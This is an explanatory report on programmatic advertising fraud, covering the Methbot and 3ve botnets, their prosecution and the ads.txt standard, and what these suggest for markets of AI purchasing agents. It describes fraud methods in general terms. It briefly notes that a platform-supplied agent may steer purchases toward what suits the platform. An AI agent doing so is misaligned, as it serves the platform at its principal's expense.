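# What the fight against advertising fraud suggests for markets of AI agents

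## How automated ad markets and agent markets work

Programmatic advertising is the automated sale of ad space on websites, apps and internet-connected televisions. Much of this space is sold in auctions that finish while the page is still loading. The owner of the site or app is called the publisher, the space it sells is its inventory, and each showing of an ad is an impression. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) cites a forecast that programmatic trading would account for 83 percent of US digital display advertising by 2020, and an estimate that online advertising fraud caused losses of $8.2 billion a year as of 2015.

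A newer automated market has formed around AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal and can act, buy or negotiate without approval for each step. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. In October 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) described a surge in agent purchases that few had expected so soon, driven by mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. In both advertising and agent markets, buyers use software to deal with sellers they have never met, often with several companies in between. Agent markets have almost no experience in keeping cheats out, whereas the advertising industry has about a decade of it.

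### One ad sale, from page load to payment

Suppose a reader opens an article on a newspaper's website, and a shoe company wants to reach her. As the page loads, the newspaper offers the empty ad slot through a supply-side platform, a company that offers publishers' ad space to exchanges and buyers. The platform sends the offer as a bid request, a message that describes the impression. It typically includes the site, the page, some details of the reader's device, and a seller ID, which is an account number that identifies who is selling. The shoe company's side sees only this message, not the article or the reader. Even the name of the site is filled in by the seller's side. According to Index Exchange's *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for sellers*, the industry standard for bid requests recommends but does not require the domain and page fields, though an exchange can set stricter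 rules.

The seller ID is more reliable, because a platform issues it and pays the account behind it. But Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022) point out in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* that these IDs usually belong to an organization rather than a website, so several sites can share one. The buyer has to trust that the platform examined the account holder and that the site named in the message belongs with the account.

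An ad exchange, the marketplace that auctions impressions, then passes the request to demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. The shoe company's platform has milliseconds to answer. Its operator knows the platform's own bid and whether it won, but largely has to trust that the auction is fair. The auctioneer may have interests on both sides, since companies such as Google sell tools to both buyers and sellers, as Bashir and colleagues note. In September 2026 a US federal judge ordered Google to change the system behind its digital advertising monopoly but did not break up the company, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

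The winner may be another exchange, which can auction the impression again. Bashir and colleagues describe how this produces long chains between the true source of an impression and the platform that finally serves an ad. A company that sells inventory it does not own is called a reseller. To make the chain visible, a bid request can include a SupplyChain object, which lists the companies that have handled the sale but leaves out intermediaries that never handle the money. According to Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object*, the list has one entry if the newspaper sells directly through Google. If Google passes the offer to a third-party exchange, that exchange adds a second entry before sending the request on.

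So the buyer sees a list that covers only companies due to be paid, written by those companies themselves. It can compare the entries with publishers' public ads.txt files, which name the companies allowed to sell their inventory, and with the public sellers.json files of exchanges and supply-side platforms, which name the sellers they pay. The buyer still has to trust that no one has left a company out or misdescribed the one before it.

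If the shoe company wins, the exchange directs the reader's browser to the advertiser's server, which delivers the ad. The buyer's side can observe that a browser fetched the ad, but not whether a person looked at it. Bots load pages too, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) add in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents will also be able to "see" ads and click on them. The industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for views and clicks that nobody should count or pay for.

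Money passes back along the chain one company at a time. In the industry definition that BidMachine, an advertising technology company, reproduces for its clients, each advertising system pays its seller, and that seller is responsible for paying the company before it. The shoe company knows what it paid, but it can't learn from this arrangement alone how much reached the newspaper. Vekaria and colleagues explain that payment goes to the owner of the seller ID, whatever site name the message carried. This limits cheating, because someone who only copies a newspaper's ID into a bid request sends the money to the newspaper. To profit, a cheat needs its own account or a partner willing to share one.

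### One purchase through two agents

Roberts describes a Mastercard video in which a maker of granola bars gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The budget covers space on TikTok or Instagram, as well as images, music and a script. Suppose her agent hires a second agent that specializes in finding images. The second agent picks a seller on an online marketplace, and a payment provider moves the money. This longer purchase is hypothetical, but each part resembles something that companies or researchers have described.

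The purchase begins with an instruction in ordinary language, which the owner has to trust her agent to carry out as she intends. Shahidi and colleagues separate two ways this can fail: she may be unable to state everything she wants, or the agent may misread what she did state. Who supplied the agent also matters. They distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user controls and takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent gets better access to the platform's data and tools but may steer the purchase toward what suits the platform. The owner sees the images her agent brings back but not the ones it passed over. An advertiser is in much the same position with its demand-side platform.

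Next, her agent has to choose a helper. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes open service markets in which an agent finds candidates through registries or marketplaces and selects among them by their capability descriptions and reputation records. The candidates may not share an identity provider, evaluation standard or reputation system, so a high score earned in one place may mean little in another. Like a bid request, a capability description is supplied by the party that wants the sale, and the buyer reads it without seeing the thing described.

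When the second agent approaches the seller, the seller has to decide whether this software may spend the money of a granola company it has never heard of. Card payments were not built for that situation. According to an earlier version of AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, existing payment systems assume that a person is directly using a trusted website or app. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the checking among several parties. The owner approves either the exact purchase or a set of limits on it, on a screen that no language model controls. The merchant checks that the agent may buy these particular items. A credential provider, which holds the payment method, checks that the agent may use it. All these checks must run in conventional, deterministic code, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker.

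These rules cover one shopping agent. Their designers think one agent could in principle pass its authority to another, but version 0.2 does not specify how. The seller of the images would therefore have to accept, without a standard way to check, that the second agent works for the first and the first for the granola company. A reseller creates the same gap in an ad sale, but passes along ad space rather than permission to buy.

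Then the credential provider releases a payment credential, the merchant's processor takes the money, and the parties receive signed receipts. In a dispute, AP2's records can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. They don't show whether the photographer exists or whether the seller had the right to license the pictures. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* places the most serious risks of such a market before the work, when an agent decides whom to believe, and after it, when somebody has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

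### Who, by what right, by what path, and is it true

Both purchases raise four questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another. Authentication establishes who a party is. Authorization establishes what it may do and who gave it permission. Provenance records where a good or message came from and who handled it. Honesty here means that what the party states or implies about the good is true.

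For the newspaper's ad slot, authentication means checking whether the account really belongs to the newspaper. Domain spoofing, which is selling an impression under the name of a website it does not come from, is a failure of authentication. Authorization means checking whether the newspaper allowed this exchange to sell the slot, and provenance means checking which companies the offer passed through. Honesty covers whether the other claims are true, above all the implicit claim in every bid request that a person is there to see the ad.

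A party can pass the first three checks and still cheat. Bashir and colleagues describe the old scheme of impression fraud, in which somebody sets up a seemingly legitimate website, signs contracts with ad exchanges, and sends fraudulent traffic to the site. The site sells under its own name, through an account that it opened itself, and its ads.txt file correctly lists the exchange. Because it sells directly, the SupplyChain object has a single, accurate entry, and the payment reaches the rightful account holder. All these records are accurate even though the visitors are bots, so a better signature or a fuller list of intermediaries would not help.

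A seller can also pass a check without having the property the check is meant to establish. Vekaria and colleagues give the example of a respectable sports site that lends its seller ID to an unrelated, low-quality site for a share of the revenue. The basic checks succeed, but the buyer is wrong about who has been vetted.

The protocols for agents divide along similar lines. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) matches several of them to the problems they address. MCP, a standard from the AI company Anthropic, lets an agent reach a resource. x402, the payment protocol that Mastercard's tool is built on, lets it pay. ERC-8004, a proposal from the developers of the Ethereum blockchain, deals with whether an agent is who it claims to be and whether it has behaved well. Past behavior is often a good clue to honesty, but it cannot show that a new delivery matches its description.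 *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* draws a similar boundary: shared ledgers can make identities, commitments and payments checkable, but other methods are needed to test an agent's capabilities, identify the model behind it and judge the quality of its work.

### What hidden quality does to prices

Fraud costs honest sellers money even when nobody impersonates them. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, with used cars as his example, and the same reasoning applies to ad space.

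Suppose a batch of a thousand ad impressions is worth $10 to an advertiser if people see the ads, and nothing if bots do. Advertisers know what share of batches is genuine but can't tell which ones are. If 80 of every 100 are genuine, the average batch is worth $8, so no sensible advertiser bids more than that. At that price, honest publishers get $2 less than their batches are worth, while fraudsters get $8 for worthless ones and so have an incentive to produce more.

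Suppose the mix worsens to 60 genuine batches and 40 fake ones. The price drops to $6. Publishers who spend $7 a batch on reporters and editors now lose money on every sale, so they stop selling. If they supplied 20 of the 60 genuine batches, the market is left with 40 genuine and 40 fake, and the price drops again, to $5. The fraudster also earns less per batch, but bots cost much less than reporters, so the honest sellers are the ones who leave. Each departure lowers the average value of a batch, and therefore the price, which puts pressure on the publisher with the next-highest costs.

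A buyer who could sort the batches would pay $10 for the genuine ones, and the publishers with reporters could return to the market. Honest sellers therefore have good reason to pay for proof of quality. But proof raises the price only if fraudsters cannot get it just as cheaply. The website with the robot audience can publish a perfect ads.txt file for almost nothing, so the file does not screen out sellers like it or raise the average quality of the batches on sale.

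The arithmetic applies only if buyers never find out what they bought. Buyers who do find out can withhold part of the money. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which AI agents hire one another, and the agent that posted a job reviews the finished work before choosing to pay between half the agreed price and all of it. Bad work on a $10 job can therefore cost the buyer $5 instead of $10. Because this rule also tempts buyers to underpay for good work, the market keeps a reputation record for buyers too, and the researchers count how often a buyer pays less than 95 percent of the winning bid. The rule helps only if the buyer can judge the finished work. An advertiser that cannot tell bots from readers even afterwards would not know when to withhold the money.

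### Grounds for comparison

The two markets are similar mainly in structure. In both, the buyer acts on machine-readable descriptions supplied by interested parties, and single purchases are too quick or too small for a person to inspect. An ad platform has milliseconds to complete each one. Roberts expects agents to make 27-cent payments practical, and no one will spend five minutes investigating a purchase that small. Both markets also allow for intermediaries, which may deal only with their immediate neighbors in the chain, so a false statement made near one end can reach the other unchanged.

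New identities are also easy to create in both markets. Shahidi and colleagues warn that someone banned from a platform can open more accounts, and that one party behind many identities is harder to detect when agents do the dealing. The two markets have also begun to overlap. The granola maker's agent spends part of its $400 on ad space, so problems in the ad market affect that agent too.

Researchers have more real-world evidence about ad markets than about agent markets. Bashir and colleagues tracked the ads.txt files of the web's 100,000 most popular sites for 15 months. Much of what researchers know about cheating among agents comes from test markets like *Diagon*, where the researchers wrote the rules and nobody's livelihood depended on the outcome.

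## Methbot and 3ve: selling fake audiences on fake websites

Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve") were advertising frauds that operated between 2014 and 2018. Both sold ad space on counterfeit web pages and used software to imitate human visitors. White Ops, a fraud-detection company now called HUMAN, exposed Methbot in December 2016. While White Ops and Google were assessing Methbot's effects, they noticed the first signs of 3ve. The criminal case that followed made the operators' messages and revenue records public, so outsiders can compare the industry's estimates of the fraud with the money the fraudsters received.

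### Posing as an ad network

Aleksandr Zhukov, the Russian who ran Methbot, couldn't get paid just by copying publishers' names, so he also posed as an intermediary. His company, Media Methane, claimed to be an ad network, a business that places ads on many publishers' sites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), other ad networks agreed to pay Media Methane to place their ad tags, the placeholders that ads load into, with real publishers. Zhukov put the tags on his own pages instead.

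These pages were mostly blank apart from a space for an ad, and they ran on more than 1,900 rented servers in data centers in Dallas and elsewhere. Each page was disguised as a well-known publisher's, and Zhukov chose the names partly by searching for lists of the most popular domains. The servers also faked the audience, using an automated browser that scrolled, moved a pretend mouse, played videos and appeared to have logged in to social media. The payment for each ad passed through a supply-side platform and an ad network to Media Methane, and each company on the way took a fee.

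Thousands of readers connecting from a Dallas data center would have looked suspicious. Every connection to the internet has a numerical address, and public registers record who holds it. Zhukov leased more than 650,000 addresses and, with others, filed false register entries that made them look like home connections. According to the indictment, in May 2016 a colleague told a leasing company to relabel about 261,000 of them and spread them over more cities. He also wanted fewer addresses in certain small towns, to match their populations.

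Sergey Ovsyannikov, a Kazakh who had advised Methbot on its disguises and bought some of its traffic, started his own operation in December 2015. It used real people's computers, which had genuine home internet addresses, so it needed no false register entries. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) describes how victims installed malicious software that posed as an update for Chrome, Firefox or Flash. The infected computer then opened a browser that its owner could not see, fetched a counterfeit page from the fraudsters' servers and offered the ad space for sale.

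Google and White Ops called this operation 3ve.2 and treated it as one of three connected parts of 3ve. In 3ve.1, the bots ran in data centers and sent their traffic through infected computers or through blocks of addresses hijacked from companies. In 3ve.3, the bots used addresses from other data centers, which made them easier to detect but gave them more bandwidth. There were signs that all three also sold visits to websites that wanted a bigger audience.

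### Billions of requests, millions of dollars

Google and White Ops estimated that 3ve produced between 3 billion and 12 billion or more bid requests a day at its peak. The lower figure is what a single buying platform may have received. The higher figure covers the whole supply chain and may count some ad slots more than once, because the same slot can pass through several auctions. 3ve used over 60,000 accounts that sold ad space, over 10,000 counterfeited websites and over 1 million internet addresses, with up to 700,000 infected computers active at a time.

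A bid request is only an offer, and most of these offers earned nothing. According to the Justice Department, Methbot's operators logged more than 442 million bid requests, 16 million ad impressions and $56,000 in revenue on one day in October 2016. About one bid request in 28 led to an impression, and a thousand impressions brought in about $3.50.

White Ops had published a far higher estimate. According to a 2016 Business Insider report, the company calculated that Methbot faked up to 400 million video views a day and cost its victims up to $5 million a day. At that rate, losses would have passed $7 million on the second day, yet prosecutors later proved roughly that total for more than two years of operation. The 400 million "views" are close to the 442 million bid requests in the operators' records, which suggests that White Ops counted offers of ad space as sales.

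The court's figure also has limits. *United States v. Zhukov* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2023) upheld a loss of $7.6 million, based on Google's calculation of what advertisers paid for ads sent to Methbot's addresses. That calculation may omit purchases Google could not see, but a large undercount would be hard to reconcile with the operators' own daily takings.

Prosecutors alleged that 3ve brought in more than $29 million from January 2016 through May 2017, which also works out at about $56,000 a day. They charged only one version of 3ve.2, and their figure covers a period that ended well over a year before the scheme did, so the total for all of 3ve is unknown. At Methbot's rate, 3 billion requests would have earned about $380,000 a day. But Bjorke (2018), in *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the "3ve" ad fraud operation*, cautioned that growth in 3ve's bid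 requests did not necessarily mean growth in charges to advertisers.

### Why blocking addresses failed

The usual response to a bot is to put its internet address on a blocklist so that ad companies refuse its traffic. Google and White Ops concluded that this would interrupt 3ve only briefly. About a third of the addresses in 3ve.2 changed every four weeks, because internet providers reassigned addresses, owners cleaned up their computers, and malware infected new ones. By the end of a month, a blocklist that was complete at the start would have been missing much of the traffic and blocking some households with uninfected computers.

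When an address used by 3ve.1 was blocked, the operators switched to another and kept running the same bot software in the data center. At first they hijacked addresses through disused company networks. In late 2017, after ad companies had blocked many of these, they began to impersonate networks that were still active. Blocking an entire active network would also have shut out its legitimate users.

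According to the indictment, Ovsyannikov's group also tested more than 9.7 million addresses over about four months to see whether a security company had already flagged them. Ovsyannikov warned his colleagues not to send a flagged bot to any supply-side platform that relied on the company that had flagged it. They could still send it to other platforms, so a discovery by one detection company protected only that company's clients.

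### Letting the fraud run

White Ops had responded to Methbot by releasing the full list of its known addresses, more than 570,000 according to Krebs on Security (2016). It argued that publishing the details was the only way to shut the operation down. Methbot stopped, but its operators also tried to destroy the evidence. They deleted more than 26,000 emails from one account and 96,000 from another, along with all their messages on the project-management site where they had planned the work. Ovsyannikov's operation, by then a year old, continued for almost two more years.

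With 3ve, the investigators kept quiet so that they could map the servers, the malware and the way the money came in before the operators had a reason to change them. The Drum (2018) reports that the investigators tracked the operation covertly for well over a year.

Google and White Ops spent part of that time getting the malware to run. It checked for security software before it started, and it committed ad fraud only on computers in certain places and with certain internet providers. The two companies needed help from two security firms, Proofpoint and Malwarebytes, to get past these defenses. Meanwhile, FBI agents visited more than a dozen homes and businesses around New York, told the owners that their computers were infected, and asked permission to monitor the machines. The monitoring led the agents to the servers that controlled the malware, as BuzzFeed News' *I Wonder What Will Happen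 Next* (2018) recounts from court files.

Advertisers bore some of the cost of waiting. Google set up defenses for its own customers and credited advertisers for fake traffic, but 3ve kept selling. According to the indictment, on May 17, 2018, an infected computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, loaded an ad for a nonprofit hospital in nearby West Islip on a page that nobody saw.

Ending the operation required cooperation between ad companies, antivirus firms and law enforcement, which do not normally work together. Ad companies could see the bid requests but not the infected computers, which were the antivirus firms' specialty. Neither could seize servers or arrest anyone, so they needed law enforcement. BuzzFeed News describes a meeting of about 30 people at which FBI agents, Google and White Ops explained the problem to others in the industry. Axios' *Authorities stop giant digital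 ad fraud scheme* (2018) reports that dozens of private groups, many of them competitors, took part in the effort.

The takedown followed Ovsyannikov's arrest in Malaysia in October 2018. *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2018) reports that the FBI took control of 31 internet domains and searched 89 servers under court warrants. The office also thanked authorities in eight countries, including Malaysia and Switzerland. Bid requests from 3ve.2 fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

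### Charges, convictions and sentences

A federal court in Brooklyn unsealed the indictment on November 27, 2018. Its 13 counts charged eight men with crimes including wire fraud, computer intrusion, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. Three of the eight were in custody: Ovsyannikov, Zhukov and Ovsyannikov's assistant, Yevgeniy Timchenko. The authorities had found Zhukov in Bulgaria and Timchenko in Estonia.

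Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in September 2019 and faced up to 42 and 40 years in prison, respectively, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*. A later announcement, *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* (2022), confirms that a court had sentenced both men but does not give the terms. The $15.1 million recovered is about half of the $29 million that prosecutors attributed to the scheme.

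In May 2021, after three weeks of evidence, a jury convicted Zhukov of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to commit both. White Ops' list of addresses helped convict him, because an FBI computer scientist matched it to addresses stored on his servers. That November, a judge sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, less than the $4.8 million that prosecutors said he had pocketed (*Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, 2021). The appeals court upheld the conviction, the loss estimate and the forfeiture in April 2023.

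The other five defendants were at large when the court unsealed the charges, and prosecutors announced no further arrests through May 2022. At least one of the five was living in Crimea, and BuzzFeed News noted that Russia and the United States have no extradition treaty. SearchSecurity's *'King of Fraud' sentenced for Methbot botnet operation* (2021) cites a spokesman for the prosecutors as saying that at least four more people had helped with Methbot and were never charged.

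### Deterrence, and the 60,000 accounts

Zhukov was sentenced seven years after Methbot began. Google and White Ops had hoped that prosecution would deter fraudsters, because losing illicit profits in a shutdown had never stopped them from starting another operation. Ovsyannikov, for example, knew Methbot from the inside and did not quit when it was exposed in December 2016, though he had not yet seen anyone face worse than exposure. An executive at HUMAN said in AdExchanger's *Conviction Of Russian Ad Fraudster Sets Precedent* (2021) that Zhukov's was the first ad fraud case to reach federal criminal prosecution, and predicted that the threat of prosecution would make others hesitate.

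Shailin Dhar, who ran a rival measurement company, told the same publication that a hundred other networks would replace the traffic these men had sold. Neither man offered figures, and both worked for companies that sell protection against fraud. Dhar was at least partly right, since later botnets in phones and TV boxes show that the convictions did not deter everyone. The convictions did remove two organizers, and the chance of arrest now depends heavily on where a fraudster lives and travels.

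The 60,000 seller accounts also raise the question of how so many sellers of worthless ad space got into the market. Google and White Ops do not explain who opened the accounts. Some may have belonged to real publishers or resellers that had bought 3ve's traffic, perhaps without knowing what it was. Spreading the sales across so many accounts kept each one inconspicuous. If $29 million were divided equally among the 60,000 accounts, each would have received less than $500 over 17 months, or under $30 a month. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures cover different parts of 3ve, but few exchanges would spend much time investigating a seller that small.

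A check of company papers would probably not have caught the larger sellers either. Ovsyannikov's front companies won agreements with legitimate advertising firms, and 3ve had seats on legitimate exchanges, according to AdExchanger. One of the fronts, Adzos, did exist as a company and had a website that promised advertisers success, but Ovsyannikov admitted after his arrest that 97 to 98 percent of its revenue was not legitimate.

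Companies close to the fraud also had little reason to look harder, since they earned more when it grew. In December 2016, according to the indictment, an employee of an ad network sent Ovsyannikov a list of publishers' domains on which ads sold well and asked him to increase his traffic. The next day Timchenko added ten of those domains to a list titled "New companies for spoofing." The network later paid more than $340,000 for that month's traffic. It is unclear from the indictment whether the employee knew the traffic was fake. In Zhukov's case, however, the judges described one of his customers, Verta Media, as a co-conspirator.

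The publishers, by contrast, lost money to the counterfeits and could have said at once that they had never hired these sellers. Google and White Ops estimated that industry-wide enforcement of publishers' ads.txt files would have blocked more than 80 percent of the ad space 3ve offered.

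## ads.txt: a public list of authorized sellers

Until 2017, buyers had no quick way to check whether a publisher had authorized a seller. In May of that year the IAB Tech Lab, a nonprofit consortium that develops technical standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt so that publishers could publicly list their authorized sellers. IAB Tech Lab (2017) presented it as a tool to prevent the sale of counterfeit ad space. Google's Per Bjorke already knew about 3ve when he worked on ads.txt. He said in AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators* that the scale of the spoofing made the work more urgent, and the group had a public standard within six months.

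### Checking two bid requests

An ads.txt file is a plain text file that a publisher puts at the top level of its own website, where anyone can read it. These two lines come from an example by Richter and Levitte (2017), in *Ads.txt Specification Version 1.0*:

```
greenadexchange.com, 12345, DIRECT, d75815a79
silverssp.com, 9675, RESELLER, f496211
```

Each line authorizes one account. It begins with the web domain of an exchange or supply-side platform, followed by the account number that appears in that company's bid requests. DIRECT means the publisher controls the account itself. RESELLER means the publisher has allowed another company to control the account and resell the space. The optional code at the end identifies the exchange or platform to a certification body, such as the industry's Trustworthy Accountability Group.

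Suppose this file belongs to a newspaper. A buying platform has no time to fetch it during an auction, so it saves copies of publishers' files beforehand. Under the specification, a copy expires after seven days unless the site sets another period. When a bid request arrives from greenadexchange.com with the newspaper's domain and account 12345, the platform finds that exchange and account in its copy of the newspaper's file and can bid.

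Another request from the same exchange also has the newspaper's domain, but its account is 88888, which belongs to a fraudster with a blank page and some bots. No line in the file matches, so the platform refuses the request. The fraudster could put 12345 in the request instead, but then the exchange would pay the newspaper.

If the newspaper has no file, the platform cannot tell the two requests apart, and under the specification no seller counts as unauthorized. A file that lists no sellers makes every seller unauthorized. Bashir and colleagues found such a file at YouTube, which meant that nobody was authorized to sell its ad space through an exchange.

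A mobile app has no website of its own where a buyer could look for an ads.txt file, so the Tech Lab introduced app-ads.txt in March 2019. As Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers* explains, the buyer's software finds the app in an app store, follows the link to the developer's website and reads the file there.

A match shows only that whoever controls the web domain has authorized this account, at this exchange, to sell the domain's ad space. This evidence is good because outsiders can't normally put a file on the newspaper's website. But because the permission covers an account rather than a single impression, a match doesn't show that the impression the buyer is bidding on came from the newspaper's site, or that a person is there to see the ad.

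Exchanges did not reliably fill that gap. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* describes large supply-side platforms serving ads on websites owned by Gannett, a newspaper publisher, even though the bid requests contained the wrong page address.

The gap is widest on RESELLER lines. Account 9675 belongs to another company, which may sell space for many sites. If that company puts the newspaper's name on someone else's ad space, the request still matches the file. *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020) argues that ads.txt forces buyers to trust authorized resellers blindly, even though a reseller may have received the offer from an unauthorized source.

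### What 16 publishers found in 2017

Sixteen publishers, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and the Daily Mail, checked in 2017 how much ad space exchanges were offering in their names. Three buying platforms, run by Google, Amobee and Quantcast, provided data on the space offered to them, and the publishers compared it with reports from their own ad servers. According to Digiday's *Study*, the publishers found, on average, 10 display ad exchanges and 24 video ad exchanges falsely claiming access to their sites. In the worst cases, only one in 400 video impressions and one in 23 display impressions offered under a publisher's name were authentic.

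Video was the more attractive target because it sold for higher prices. The New York Times did not sell video on the open exchanges, so any such offer in its name was unauthorized.

The study's best-known estimate is that advertisers spent $3.5 million a day on fake video inventory, or about $1.3 billion a year. In *Google study warns of widespread video ad fraud, encourages wider ads.txt takeup*, Shields (2017) reports that this figure is based on up to 700 million false requests a day and a price of $5 per thousand video ads. Multiplying these numbers gives exactly $3.5 million, so the estimate seems to assume that every false request led to a sale.

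White Ops' estimate for Methbot appears to have the same flaw. If the fake video space in the 2017 study sold at Methbot's rate of one sale for every 28 bid requests, it would have cost advertisers about $125,000 a day. The true rate may have been quite different, but $3.5 million is better understood as the asking price of the counterfeit space than as money advertisers lost. This calculation does not affect the finding that dozens of exchanges were offering space they had no right to sell.

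The participants discussed running a similar study the next year to see whether ads.txt had reduced unauthorized selling, but had not set a date.

### Why adoption was fast

Publishers were slow to adopt ads.txt at first. Only 13 percent of the 10,000 most popular websites posted a file in the first 100 days, according to Digiday's *5 things we learned about ads.txt in 2017*. Some publishers' technical teams were busy with other projects, and some publishers did not understand how they would benefit. Their doubts were reasonable, since a file protects a publisher only if buyers check it, and buyers gain little from checking until many publishers have files.

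Google could break this deadlock because it ran both a large exchange and tools for buyers. In the fall of 2017 it announced that several of its most popular ad products would start checking the files. Digiday's *‘It can be good to have a big stick’* reports that adoption jumped to 44 percent between mid-September and the end of October.

Google then tightened its rules in stages. It began blocking unauthorized sellers in November 2017, according to *New ads.txt-only inventory control in Display & Video 360* (Maurer, 2018). This affected only sites that had posted a file. In July 2018 Google gave advertisers an option to avoid sites without one. Bashir and colleagues report that it also announced that, from the end of that year, buying platforms in its exchange would by default buy only impressions that ads.txt could authenticate. Advertisers could still opt out, but a site without a file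 would lose the business of everyone who kept the default.

The file was also easy to adopt, because a publisher had to write only a few lines of text and bid requests already had a field for the account number. An honest publisher that adopted it could get rid of counterfeits that were undercutting its prices. Sam Tingleff, the Tech Lab's chief technology officer, told AdExchanger that the problem was urgent but technically not that difficult, and that all the participants wanted the standard to succeed.

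With ads.txt, unauthorized resellers would lose the ad space they sold, and buying platforms would lose fees on any counterfeit space they refused. The Trade Desk, AppNexus and MediaMath joined Google in promising to filter out unauthorized sellers. But Digiday's *‘It’s not the silver bullet’* noted it was unclear how many other buying platforms would follow, since filtering could reduce their profits.

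Google's current rules are stricter for websites and mobile apps than for television. Its buying platform, Display & Video 360, does not buy from sellers missing from a publisher's file, whatever settings the advertiser chooses. By default, it also does not buy space on websites or mobile apps that have no file. But it does buy space on TV apps without a file, so a TV app can avoid the check by not posting one.

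### Errors and unauthorized purchases

Bashir and colleagues collected ads.txt files 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019. Over that period, the share of the 100,000 most popular websites with a file rose from 13 to 20 percent. Many of these sites carry no ads or don't sell them through exchanges, so the researchers also looked at just the sites that showed ads from real-time auctions. By April 2019, 62 percent of those had a file, up from 47 percent a year earlier. Among the thousand most popular sites, 87 percent of those selling by auction had one.

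Many of the files contained mistakes. One publisher in ten had at least one invalid line. Across all the crawls, the files named 2,381 different seller domains, 1,346 of which did not exist. Some were typing errors, such as "rubicnproject.com" for "rubiconproject.com". Other publishers entered a real domain but the wrong one, such as doubleclick.net, where Google's auctions ran, instead of google.com.

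Mistakes like these mostly harm honest publishers, because buyers reject their genuine ad space. In *Tales From The Ads.txt Trenches*, Hewetson describes a publisher that asked two sellers to confirm that its file was correct. Both did, yet buyers could not verify its ad space through either seller. The publisher had misread one seller's complicated instructions, and the other seller was apparently leaving the publisher's ID out of its bid requests. Hewetson's company, which ran a buying platform, discovered the problem only because it was testing its 1,000 biggest sites.

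The files were also getting longer. The median number of valid lines rose from 25 to 40 in a year, and a third of the files had at least 100. Arcamax.com authorized the most companies, 168, which held a total of 3,617 accounts. The site itself controlled only 434 of those accounts.

The researchers tested whether companies followed the files by having an automated browser visit each site and record the chain of companies that delivered each ad. In April 2019, 77 percent of the publishers with files had ads only from companies they had authorized, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Violations tended to happen further along the chain, after an impression had already been sold at least once. Most of the companies that bought from unauthorized sellers were themselves exchanges or supply-side platforms, and eight of them were among the 20 sellers that publishers listed most often. Several of these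 companies had publicly called for strict enforcement.

The improvement is real, but it is little evidence about spoofing, because the browser visited genuine websites and a spoofed impression comes from a counterfeit page elsewhere. The researchers also compared company names rather than account numbers, so an unlisted account at a listed exchange would have passed as authorized.

Bashir and colleagues say they could not measure the effect of ads.txt on fraud. They tried to become a publisher to run controlled tests, but every exchange they contacted required a site with millions of visitors a month. The people behind 3ve's 60,000 seller accounts evidently met such requirements or got around them.

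### Did fraud fall?

White Ops and Google's 80 percent estimate for 3ve applies to early 2018 and assumes that every buyer checked the files. It suggests that most of 3ve's counterfeits used the names of sites that had a file by then, but it isn't evidence that buyers rejected the counterfeits. Employees of both companies had contributed to the standard, so the companies had an interest in the result.

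The way 3ve changed is better evidence. White Ops' Tamer Hassan told AdExchanger that widespread adoption of ads.txt forced the operators to impersonate smaller, less recognizable sites. Some evidence suggests they also moved to mobile apps, which ads.txt did not yet cover. They had little reason to stop impersonating famous publishers unless buyers were rejecting a good share of the ad space offered under those publishers' names.

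It is unclear how much income they lost, because the prosecutors' revenue figures for 3ve end in May 2017, the month the Tech Lab introduced ads.txt. Part of the operation was still sending bid requests until the arrests and seizures of October 2018, though those requests may have been finding fewer buyers. AdExchanger's headline nevertheless credits ads.txt with taking 3ve down.

Pixalate, a company that sells fraud detection, reports in *Ads.txt lowers ad fraud but invalid traffic persists* that the rate of invalid traffic was 10 percent lower on sites with ads.txt than on sites without it in the second quarter of 2018, and 22 percent lower in the third. But the rate on sites with the file rose slightly between those quarters, from 13.1 to 13.5 percent, according to MediaPost's *Fraudulent Traffic Rising, So Is Ads.txt*. Together, these figures imply that the gap widened because the rate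 on sites without the file rose more, from about 14.6 to 17.3 percent.

Fraudsters may have moved to sites without an ads.txt file, as 3ve did. Well-run sites may also have adopted ads.txt and left a worse group without it, which would have widened the gap even if the file had no effect. Pixalate's rates also cover more than 35 kinds of invalid traffic, and domain spoofing is only one of them.

Later comparisons of apps have the same weakness. In the second quarter of 2019, soon after app-ads.txt appeared, the rate of invalid traffic was 19.4 percent for apps with the file and 30 percent for apps without it, according to Pixalate's *Apps with app-ads.txt have 13% less IVT* (2020). The early adopters may already have been more careful developers. In *Pixalate Q2 2022 IVT Benchmarks*, Shetty (2022) found that invalid traffic was twice as likely on Roku TV apps without the file as on those with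 it, but the relationship was much weaker on Amazon's Fire TV. If the file itself were preventing fraud, the difference between apps with and without it should be more similar in the two stores.

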